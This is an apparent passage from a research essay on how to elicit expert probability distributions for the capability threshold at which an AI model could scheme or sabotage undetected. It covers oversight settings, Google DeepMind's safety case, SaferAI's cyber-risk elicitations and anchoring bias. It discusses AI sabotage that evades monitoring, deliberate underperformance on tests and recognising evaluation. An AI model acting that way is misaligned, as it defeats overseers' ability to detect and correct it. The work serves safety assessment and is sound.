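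The review has weaknesses too. Its claim that surroundings lower the threshold is plausible, but it comes from brainstorming and analysis, and the reviewers ran no experiment to measure the effect. They repeatedly complain that the tests examine the language model in isolation, yet they also describe it working as an agent on a Linux system with access to its own code. Google DeepMind ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold that helped it plan. The tests mainly lack memory across sessions and the tools, monitors and reviewers of a real deployment. The reviewers also misstate the threshold in one appendix, despite having spent three months on it. They write that the company requires top human-level ability in both stealth and situational awareness, when it asks for only basic situational awareness.

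### Google DeepMind's own caveats

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten of them as doubts that Google DeepMind had already noted in its safety case. Several of these directly concern the stealth threshold. An AI may act faster than its overseers can follow or have more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee. It may also have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that no reviewer understands, and so need less stealth. The company also acknowledged that oversight of AI could be weaker than oversight of staff, especially if engineers have to review large volumes of AI-written code, and that economic pressure could weaken it further.

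The tests may also be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage in practice. The model may have underperformed on purpose or recognised that it was being tested, and a better scaffold might have raised its scores. There were very few human results for comparison, and they were noisy. Phuong and colleagues advised taking the human results "with a pinch of salt" and called their own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

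They still expected the conclusion to hold for the near future, by which they meant immediate successors within about four months. That period ended long ago, so the case supports no conclusion about current models. The reviewers complain that the company neither put numbers on these doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. A threshold distribution would provide some of those numbers. For example, an expert who took the caveats about speed and opportunity seriously could put 40% of the probability on thresholds below top human-level stealth.

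It is also unclear how much Google DeepMind meant to rely on the case. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it. But four months after the case appeared, Google DeepMind described its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" in version 3.0 of its safety framework. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

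Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published ten days before the review, takes more account of the deployment setting. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the company periodically reassesses the risk. It can consider how widely it deploys the model, how strong its defences are, and what the model does in high-risk internal work. If the risk from internal use is too high, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The level itself still assumes "basic oversight mechanisms" in every setting. This approach is reasonable for a company because its staff can assess each deployment when it comes up. Experts who give a distribution for T in advance can't do that, so they need to know the setting before they answer.

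### A separate distribution for each threat model

The remedy is to elicit F once for each threat model m:

F(s | m) = P(T ≤ s, if threat model m holds)

The organisers write out each scenario in full, using the checklist from the previous section, and get a complete distribution for it before moving on to the next. They can start choosing scenarios from existing documents, such as Google DeepMind's three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions). Anthropic (2025) also considers specific pathways to catastrophic harm one by one in its pilot risk report, beginning with "diffuse sandbagging", or underperformance spread across safety research. For the setting, the reviewers offer a model of a deployed AI system with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, the agent's memory and tools, the monitors, the logs and the procedure for incidents. Two scenarios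 that differ in any of these components may need different distributions.

Each extra scenario takes more of the experts' time, so it helps to know how much difference the setting makes. An invented example has two threat models. Under light oversight, the agent keeps notes and an engineer reads few of its edits. Under strict oversight, the agent has no memory and an engineer reads every edit. The expert's distribution for T on Test A is a normal (bell-shaped) curve in both cases, with a standard deviation of 8 points and a median of 50 under light oversight and 85 under strict oversight. The company hasn't decided which to use, and the expert gives light oversight a probability of 0.3 and strict oversight 0.7.

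The total variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain if the expert knew the setting:

0.3 × 8² + 0.7 × 8² = 64

The other comes from not knowing the setting. The overall average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 85 = 74.5, and the two medians vary around it by

0.3 × (50 − 74.5)² + 0.7 × (85 − 74.5)² ≈ 257

The total variance is about 321, and 257 of it (80%) comes from the choice of threat model. An expert who had to cover both settings in one answer would give a standard deviation of about 18 points. More research on AI would barely reduce it. If the expert's uncertainty within each setting fell by half, from 8 points to 4, the overall standard deviation would still be 16.5. Telling the expert which setting to assume would cut it to 8 immediately.

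The 90% interval for T runs from 37 to 63 under light oversight and from 72 to 98 under strict oversight. If the question leaves the setting open, the interval widens to 42 to 97. The combined distribution has two peaks, and its average of 74.5 falls between them, where T is not very likely to be under either setting.

If half the experts on a panel silently assume light oversight and the other half strict oversight, the two groups' medians will be 35 points apart even if they agree about everything else. The panel can easily mistake this gap for a disagreement about AI. The experts could then argue at length about model capabilities without getting any closer, because their disagreement is about how often the engineer reads the code.

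The 80% figure depends on the invented numbers. If the two medians were only 10 points apart, the choice of threat model would account for about 25% of the variance, and a single question might be good enough. A quick trial with two or three experts should show the organisers which case applies.

### Mixture or minimum

Once the organisers have a distribution for each threat model, they may want a single probability that a model is capable enough to scheme. How they should combine the distributions depends on whether the settings are alternatives or exist side by side.

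If only one of the settings will hold, the right combination is a mixture, which weights each distribution by the probability of its setting:

F(s) = 0.3 × F(s | light) + 0.7 × F(s | strict)

For a model that scores 60, F is 0.894 under light oversight and 0.001 under strict oversight. The mixture is therefore about 0.27.

If the company uses both settings at once, the lower threshold governs. A model that can scheme successfully in the lightly supervised team is capable enough, however well another team supervises it. If the two thresholds are independent, the probability that at least one of them is at or below the model's score is

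1 − (1 − F(s | light)) × (1 − F(s | strict))

At a score of 60 this is about 89%. The two methods give very different pictures of the same model:

| Test A score (invented) | Light oversight | Strict oversight | One setting will hold (mixture) | Both exist at once (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| 60 | 89% | 0.1% | 27% | 89% |
| 70 | 99% | 3% | 32% | 99% |
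| 80 | 100% | 27% | 49% | 100% |
| 90 | 100% | 73% | 81% | 100% |

The mixture rises by only five percentage points between scores of 60 and 70, because a model in that range is almost certainly capable enough to scheme under light oversight and still almost certainly not capable enough under strict oversight.

The weights in a mixture have to be probabilities that a setting will hold, but 0.3 and 0.7 could easily be mistaken for shares of a company's work. If 30% of its teams use light oversight and 70% use strict oversight, both settings exist and the answer at a score of 60 is 89%. Using those shares as mixture weights would give 27% and badly understate the risk. People who know the company's plans are probably better placed to estimate the probabilities than experts on AI deception are.

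This matters for Google DeepMind's safety case because the reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Oversight is bound to vary between teams in a company that size, so the relevant threshold would be the one for the least supervised team with enough access to do severe harm.

The distribution of the minimum depends on how the thresholds are related. An expert who misjudges how well test scores carry over to real work will probably do so for every setting, so the thresholds will tend to be too low or too high together. This hardly matters in the example, because light oversight accounts for nearly all of the 89%. It matters more with many similar settings. If each of ten settings has an F of 5%, the probability that at least one threshold is at or below the score is 40% if the thresholds are independent,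 but only 5% if they always rise and fall together. The organisers can ask the experts, "If you learned that T was lower than you expected in this setting, how would you change your answer for the next one?"

The settings also have to involve comparable harm. If one scenario ends with a spoiled experiment and another with a billion-dollar loss, the spoiled experiment will nearly always have the lower threshold, and the minimum will give no information about the larger loss. A separate minimum for each level of harm is better.

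When the developer controls the setting and has already chosen it, neither method is needed, and the developer can use the distribution for that setting as long as the choice lasts. Suppose the company adopts strict oversight, but there is a 10% chance that it slips back to light oversight under deadline pressure. For a model that scores 60, the probability of being capable enough to scheme rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Almost all of the 9% comes from the possible lapse, so the company would gain more from checking that its engineers still read the edits than from testing the model again.

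## Choosing the form of the question

With the scenario settled, the organisers still have to decide what number to ask for. There are three main ways to get at T:

| Form | Example question | What the expert gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | At what score on Test A would you be 50% sure that the agent is capable enough? | Quantiles of T |
| Score by score | If an agent can do every task up to task X, how often would it succeed? | A success rate at each level |
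| Item by item | How likely is an agent that is only just capable enough to get this item right? | A probability for each test item |

The direct form gives a threshold distribution without any conversion. The other two may be easier to answer, but the analyst has to convert the answers into a threshold, which can introduce large errors.

### Asking for the threshold itself

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have tried the direct form on a different threshold. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to replace all the programmers at an AI company, a milestone similar to the "superhuman coder" of the group's earlier forecasts. The model extrapolates AI's time horizon on coding tasks, using the human task time scale described earlier. Each forecaster must supply the time horizon that the milestone requires. The group calls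 this input a guess and runs the model many times with different values to reflect the uncertainty.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required time horizon, at an 80% success rate, was one year, and Eli Lifland's was 125 years. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed the gap mostly to Kokotajlo's beliefs that the AI didn't need to be as reliable and that the tasks it had to take over were shorter. They differed on task length partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel, so some of their disagreement was about what the question meant.

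A 125-fold gap is about seven doublings, which would take about 31 months at Lifland's estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. In the model, the gap delays the milestone by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because the doublings speed up. A date forecast can therefore be useful even when the threshold is very vague, but a safety argument requires a more precise threshold because the developer has to know which side of it a particular model is on.

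According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An expert can reasonably learn from a new model what a given score means in practice. But if the threshold moves every time a good model comes out, a developer can't use it as a fixed line.

Critics have objected to both the scale and the milestone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, points out that changing one assumption about how time horizons grow can move the milestone from 2028 to 2049, and suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates how much the measure can depend on the reliability required. It predicted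 that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. A reader of the blog run by Lifland's group objected that the milestone is defined by a choice no company will ever face, between firing all its programmers and giving up AI for coding. The group accepted this weakness but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

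By August, the forecasters had accepted much of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. (An expert who thought this would need the "above the scale" option on an elicitation form for T.) They added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They gave uplift the most weight because they found it much clearer how much uplift the milestone required. Kokotajlo's median was a 20-fold speed-up. The latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

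Experts on T would probably also give better estimates with a measure close to scheming itself. The share of simulated sabotage attempts that get past a reviewer is a more natural scale for "enough to scheme" than the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right.

The direct form also comes in two logically equivalent versions. The organisers can name a probability and ask for the score, or name a score and ask for the probability that T is at or below it. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the similar choice between naming years and naming percentiles had huge effects on the forecasts. It would be sensible to ask for quantiles first, then check a few by naming the scores and asking for the probabilities. If an expert gives a 25% quantile of 56 and later says that the probability of T being at or below 56 is 45%, at least one of the answers needs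 more thought.

### The Cybench pilot

The best example of the score-by-score form in AI is the cybercrime workshop that Murray and colleagues ran for SaferAI, a research non-profit. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into an S&P 500 company's systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds at one step, creating the malware, assuming that it had completed the earlier steps and had full access to an AI model.

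The researchers picked five Cybench tasks related to writing malware. Cybench ranks its tasks by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed:

| Task | First solve time | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Analysing a malicious script |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Exploiting a memory error in a program |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Getting past a filter on Python commands |
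| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Escaping from a restricted Python environment |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Getting past a web application's firewall |

For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI model could solve. They started from a 25% baseline that professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per task. The experts read a description of the task and entered an estimate and a short reason in a shared spreadsheet (7.5 minutes). They then looked at each other's answers and discussed them with a moderator (5 minutes), and gave a final estimate (2.5 minutes). The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

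Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and nine took part. The researchers split the nine into two groups, because some people tend not to be heard in groups larger than five. They put experts from the same organisation in different groups. Two experts left after an hour. Of the seven who answered everything, the researchers excluded the two who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

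The experts' range of 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark is wide mainly because the groups disagreed. For a model that could solve Frog WAF, the three remaining experts in Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both gave 38%.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder tasks were close to real malware work. Group B thought each task was an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. They added that few people know how to use an AI model effectively for such work. Both groups had the same information about the tasks but disagreed about what the test measures, so more results of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recognise this and recommend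 tests that are closer to the real activity.

After five minutes of discussion, one Group B expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, which looks like a corrected misunderstanding. But the discussion may also have made the answers more alike. The two who stayed to the end gave identical final answers on four of the five tasks, so they should probably count for less than two independent opinions. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

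### Turning success rates into thresholds

The pilot's experts never gave a threshold, but their answers imply one for anybody who chooses a cut-off. Suppose that an AI model counts as "enough" when the criminals have at least a 50% chance of success. Expert 4, in Group A, gave 45% at 123 minutes and 60% at 244 minutes. On a straight line between these points, the estimate reaches 50% a third of the way along:

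123 + (50 − 45)/(60 − 45) × (244 − 123) ≈ 163 minutes

The same calculation for all five experts, at several cut-offs, gives these thresholds in minutes of first solve time:

| Cut-off | Expert 4 (A) | Expert 1 (A) | Expert 3 (A) | Expert 5 (B) | Expert 7 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | 11 | 17 | 123 | 123 |
| 40% | 32 | 32 | 165 | Never | Never |
| 50% | 163 | 184 | 218 | Never | Never |
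| 60% | 244 | 244 | 273 | Never | Never |
| 70% | 301 | 330 | 330 | Never | Never |

"Never" means not within the five tasks. Experts 5 and 7 peak at 38%, so with a 50% cut-off, two of the five experts have no threshold on this scale at all. (Expert 6, the other member of Group B, left after the second task with an estimate of 28%.)

The threshold depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 40% cuts Expert 4's threshold from 163 minutes to 32, although the expert's opinion about AI and crime hasn't changed. The expert's estimate stays at 45% between 42 and 123 minutes, so a small change in the cut-off can move the crossing from one side of that range to the other. The scale used for interpolation matters much less, since a logarithmic scale only changes Expert 4's 163 minutes to about 155.

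Expert 1's estimate crosses some cut-offs more than once. It falls from 45% for the 42-minute task to 40% for the 123-minute task, because the expert considered the longer task more tedious than creative and therefore less useful to a criminal. If the cut-off is 42%, the estimate rises above it at about 36 minutes, falls below it at about 91 and rises above it again at about 135. The analyst then has to ask the expert whether the tasks are ranked wrongly for this purpose.

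The result also depends on whether the analyst combines the experts' estimates before or after finding the thresholds. The average of the five experts' estimates crosses 50% at about 260 minutes, although none of them put the threshold near there. The median of their separate thresholds is 218 minutes, counting "never" as above the scale.

### Doubt about the threshold and chance in the outcome

A more serious flaw in the conversion above is that the expert's percentage is ambiguous. An expert who says that criminals would succeed 38% of the time may be confident that about 38 in every 100 attempts would succeed, or may not know whether nearly all or nearly none would. Only the second is doubt about where the threshold lies.

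For scheming, let R(s) be the share of deployments in which an agent with score s would succeed. The expert doesn't know R(s). A score-by-score question like the pilot's gets the average of R(s) over everything the expert thinks possible. T, as defined earlier, is the lowest score at which the agent succeeds in at least half of deployments, so provided that success never becomes rarer as the score rises,

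F(s) = P(R(s) ≥ 0.5)

Three invented experts could all answer "40%" about an agent that scores 60 and still disagree completely about T:

| What the expert believes about R(60) | Average of R(60) | F(60) |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 40% | 40% | 0% |
| It is 100% (probability 0.4) or 0% (probability 0.6) | 40% | 40% |
| It is 55% (probability 0.6) or 17.5% (probability 0.4) | 40% | 60% |

If an expert's average is m, F can be anything from 2m − 1 to 2m, within the limits of 0 and 1. F is highest when the expert thinks the success rate is either exactly 50% or zero, and lowest when the expert thinks it is either 100% or just under 50%. If Group B's 38% were an answer about scheming, F could be as high as 76%. The two experts who "never" reach the cut-off might therefore think the real success rate quite likely does. Expert 4's 75% for the hardest task would guarantee only that F is at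 least 50%.

So for each score, the organisers have to ask how often the agent would succeed, and then how sure the expert is of that rate.

### SaferAI's later method

SaferAI's method from December 2025 does this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the IDEA protocol and asks four questions about each quantity, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
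3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within your range?

The range must express the expert's uncertainty about the true value, such as an average success rate, and exclude variation between attempts. The method also defines "can solve", which the pilot had left open. An AI model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten and usually fails on anything harder. The experts should consider what else such a model could do, rather than focus on the skills the task needs.

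Answers of this kind can be turned into F. Suppose an invented expert gives the following success rates for the data-poisoning scenario and is 80% confident in each range. If the analyst treats the doubt as a bell curve centred on the best guess, the probability that the rate is at least 50% follows directly:

| Test A score (invented) | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | F(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
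| 60 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 26% |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 80 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 74% |

The best guess rises by only 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, while F rises by 48 points. F also depends on the stated confidence. If the expert were only 60% confident in the same ranges, F(60) would be about 34%. SaferAI uses beta distributions for probabilities, which are more flexible than bell curves and stay between 0% and 100%.

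Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of answers, in each of two rounds. The experts worked in their own time over weeks, and skilled forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

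The experts' ranges varied in quality. An expert whose estimate is far from everybody else's should usually be less certain, so the researchers checked whether each expert's ranges were wider where the best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The low correlations suggest that some experts gave ranges without thinking much about how wrong they might be, though this check doesn't test accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

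The method is hard to use for T for three reasons. SaferAI avoids tests made up of many small multiple-choice questions because an expert can't easily picture what a given score means, and this rules out SAD-mini. The method also assigns one test to each quantity, whereas scheming depends on both situational awareness and deceptive skill. Five levels of each would make 25 combinations for every scenario. Finally, loss of control has no baseline without AI, so the experts would have no shared starting point like the 25% used in the pilot.

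### AI models as stand-in experts

One human panel covered one scenario in nine, so SaferAI used an AI model for the rest. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of five invented cybersecurity experts. One profile in the methodology paper, the "Red Team Operator", has led simulated attacks on large companies and cares about what works in practice. Murray and colleagues told the model that it had been overconfident in the past, and asked it to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, criticise its own estimate and then give a final answer. *Scalable Delphi*, a separate project, starts from the same hope that AI models have absorbed enough technical literature to stand in for a panel, and notes that this would make risk assessment much cheaper.

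In SaferAI's tests, the stand-ins distinguished hard Cybench tasks from easy ones by their descriptions, and their estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Describing the same AI model's abilities through two different benchmarks changed the estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. On the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the stand-ins' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%.

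Other results were much worse. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the stand-ins' estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When the researchers multiplied all the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the stand-ins'. The stand-ins also varied less than the humans, possibly because five profiles of one model don't provide five independent opinions. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

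The comparison with the Cybench pilot is the least reassuring of the tests. SaferAI reports that the stand-ins agreed closely with one of the two human groups, and describes them as similar to the more conservative experts. But the two groups were more than 30 percentage points apart on the hardest task, and nobody knows which was right, so matching one of them doesn't show that the stand-ins are accurate. SaferAI accepts that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and wants to test its predictions against controlled experiments and real data on attacks.

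It also relies on human reviewers to catch bad numbers. To test this, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and showed the scenario to one expert. The expert objected to all three, suggesting 60% for one that the researchers had raised from 50% to 85%. This is encouraging, but the expert knew in advance that some numbers might be false, and a reviewer who doesn't expect this may be less alert.

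For T, it is hard to recommend stand-ins for more than drafting.

### Judging the test item by item

Exam boards have a similar problem when they set a pass mark, and many use the Angoff method. Each judge imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The average of these probabilities is the pass mark.

To apply this to T, the judge pictures an agent that is only just capable enough to succeed in the stated scenario. For a test of five items, the estimates might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

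(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 5 = 2.9 / 5 = 0.58

The judge's cut score is 58%.

The method requires experts to look at what the test contains, which the direct form doesn't. A judge who goes through SAD will soon reach a question where the model must count the tokens in a string of rare words, and will have to decide whether a schemer needs that ability. If most items are like this, the test is a poor basis for a threshold, and it is better to find out before the workshop. The method also lets two judges with different cut scores, such as 50% and 70%, look up the specific items on which they disagree.

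The weak point is that judges have to imagine an agent barely able to scheme. Nobody has knowingly met one, whereas examiners have met plenty of candidates who barely passed. Abilities that go together in people may also not go together in AI, so an agent could hide sabotage skilfully and still fail an item that looks easy. On multiple-choice tests, judges also have to remember that an agent that doesn't know the answer will sometimes guess it. With four options, an estimate of 0.2 would be below the guessing rate of 0.25.

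The 58% also gives no indication of doubt, and it would be a mistake to derive one from the item probabilities. If the items are independent, the borderline agent's score on this five-item test has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. This reflects chance in which items the agent gets right, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. On a test as long as SAD-mini, with a similar mix of probabilities, it would be less than one point. A judge's doubt about T doesn't shrink in this way. A judge who pictures too weak an agent will give estimates that are too low on nearly every item, and if they are all 0.1 too low, the cut score will be ten points too low however many items there are. The organisers therefore need to ask for a range for the cut score as a whole, which means returning to the direct form.

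### Asking about the outcome instead

A developer ultimately wants to know how likely a model is to do harm, and experts can estimate that without any threshold. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates of this kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

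One objection to SaferAI's method is that it should work like this too. Experts who know an AI model well know far more about it than its score on one benchmark, so the organisers should tell them everything about it and ask what damage they expect. Splitting the question into steps and multiplying the answers can leave out things that matter more than any single step. For instance, if an attack proves very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences. Experts may agree more easily on narrow questions, but that doesn't help if they still disagree about the overall risk. Their disagreement is then about the model that connects the steps, which the organisers chose and the experts may not accept.

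SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on elicitation supports breaking questions down. With a broad question, each expert would picture a different scenario, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about what the question meant. Splitting the question into steps also shows where the risk comes from. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to the method, also cites the first big study of nuclear reactor risk, from 1975. That study drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected it four years later, but it had written down its assumptions, so critics could challenge them one at a time.

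SaferAI warns in its methodology paper, however, that a detailed breakdown will miss some of the ways an event could happen, which experts might have allowed for in a broader judgement. Its researchers don't know whether the gain from asking narrower questions remains once the answers are multiplied together, and would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the results. They are taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

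The objection is stronger for the overall risk from a model than for T. An expert who estimates the chance of harm from scheming has to include the model's inclination to scheme, which T deliberately excludes. If the expert answers 2% to the outcome question, a developer can't tell whether the expert thinks the model is incapable or well behaved, and only the first would support a safety argument based on inability.

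The outcome question is still a useful check. Suppose an expert gives a model a 33% chance of being capable enough to scheme and a 10% chance of trying if it is. These imply about a 3% chance of successful scheming. If the same expert answers the outcome question with 15%, the organisers should ask why the two figures differ. The expert may think that a model below the threshold would still succeed occasionally over thousands of deployments, in which case "at least half of deployments" was the wrong standard to put in the question.

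For a first exercise on T, the direct form is probably best for the main question, since it gives the distribution the developer needs and takes the least time. The organisers could then ask for success rates, with ranges, at two or three scores near the expert's median. If these rates imply a very different F from the direct answer, the expert should see both sets of answers and decide which to change.

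## Keeping current scores from anchoring the answers

Most people who could answer a question about T already know roughly how well the latest models score. When asked what score would be enough to scheme, they could easily start from that number and give an estimate too close to it, which is called anchoring. But today's best score is also evidence about T. If thousands of people have used a model for a year and nobody has caught it scheming, T may well be above that model's score. The organisers need to prevent anchoring while still letting people use this evidence.

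### The anchoring experiments

In the best-known anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number from 0 to 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for the group that got 10 and 45 for the group that got 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the starting numbers by 55, so the anchoring index, which is the ratio of these differences, was about 36%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

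People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 when the product was written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 when the same numbers were in ascending order.

The anchoring effect replicates well. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study did. People who read that Chicago has more than 200,000 residents guessed about 1 million on average, while people who read that it has fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias.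 If the answers follow bell curves, an effect of that size means that the typical person given a high anchor answers higher than about 80% of the people given a low one.

The meta-analysis found little or no effect from numbers that people just happened to see. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, and that people who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less. Neither finding gives much reason to expect weak anchoring in estimates of T, because a current model's score looks highly relevant, and an expert can know a great deal about models without knowing where the threshold lies.

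Anchoring may also make distributions too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people build an interval by starting from their best estimate and moving outward too little. In most of the studies they reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 98% intervals about 30% of the time. An expert on T who starts from 85 might put almost no probability below 75, the part of the curve a developer would look to for warning about existing models.

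Researchers know less about anchoring in formal elicitation. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, give the example of a clinician who knows a study is flawed but whose estimate is still too close to its result. In a companion paper, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), they report that empirical evidence is lacking for almost every choice in designing an elicitation. Much of the advice therefore rests on experiments with students and volunteers.

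The evidence from AI is mostly anecdotal. Some participants in the Cybench pilot reported an upward push, and the 25% baseline that Murray and colleagues supplied may also have acted as an anchor. For the easiest task, all seven final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. That may have been sound judgement, since models of the time could already solve the task, but anchoring on the baseline would have produced the same answers.

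Critics raised a similar worry about the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 skilled forecasters and 89 experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. One participant suspected that people took a 10% estimate in the material as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it. But the skilled forecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%. The tournament had no comparison group that never saw the list, so we can't tell how much it affected the estimates.

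### The receding threshold

Suppose an expert starts from the best current score, moves upward until the answer seems plausible, and stops there. The threshold will always be a little above today's best model. Here is an invented expert who adds eight points to the newest SAD-mini score each time:

| Newest model | SAD-mini score | Expert's median for T (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 67% | 75% |
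| o1-preview, September 2024 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 79% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 85% | 93% |

By September 2024, a model had reached the threshold that the expert gave in March. By November 2025, another had passed the threshold that the expert gave in September 2024. The expert never thought that the newest model was probably capable enough to scheme. A developer who relied on this expert could keep saying that its model was below the threshold until a model got the maximum score on the test.

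No published panel has estimated T, so this is a prediction from the anchoring experiments. Experts' estimates can also move the other way. As the previous section described, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for automated coding after a new model impressed him.

Experts' expectations can lag far behind the models. For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most thought it would not happen until after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another of the study's milestones, on long written questions about biological threats.

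The participants may have anchored on the models they knew, or they may have underestimated the pace of progress. The study can't separate these explanations, and the participants forecast a date rather than a threshold. But the experts estimated how much the capability would raise the risk of an epidemic before they knew that a model had it. This is worth copying, because it is tempting to dismiss a milestone after learning that it has been passed.

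### What a clean record is worth

That conclusion may be partly right, and bias can be hard to separate from a sensible use of evidence even in a controlled experiment. *Fooling with facts* (2019) analyses 13,000 predictions by people who had seen numerical hints, usually about past values of the same quantity. The hints moved the predictions too much, but some movement was reasonable because the hints were relevant.

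One expert in the Cybench pilot used a current model's record as evidence. Models could already solve the easiest task, and if that ability substantially helped criminals, the expert would have expected to see some real-world effects. The same argument applies to scheming, and we can calculate how strong it is.

Take a model that people already use. Let p be the probability, before considering its record, that its score is already enough to scheme. Let d be the probability that, if the score is enough, scheming would have occurred and somebody would have seen it. There are three possibilities:

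- The score is enough and somebody has seen scheming: pd
- The score is enough but nobody has seen scheming: p(1 − d)
- The score is not enough, so there has been nothing to see: 1 − p

If nobody has seen any scheming, only the last two remain. They add up to 1 − pd, so the updated probability that the score is enough is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.30 and d = 0.40, this is 0.18 / 0.88, so the clean record lowers the probability from 30% to about 20%. If d is 0.05, the probability falls only to 29%. If d is 0.90, it falls to 4%.

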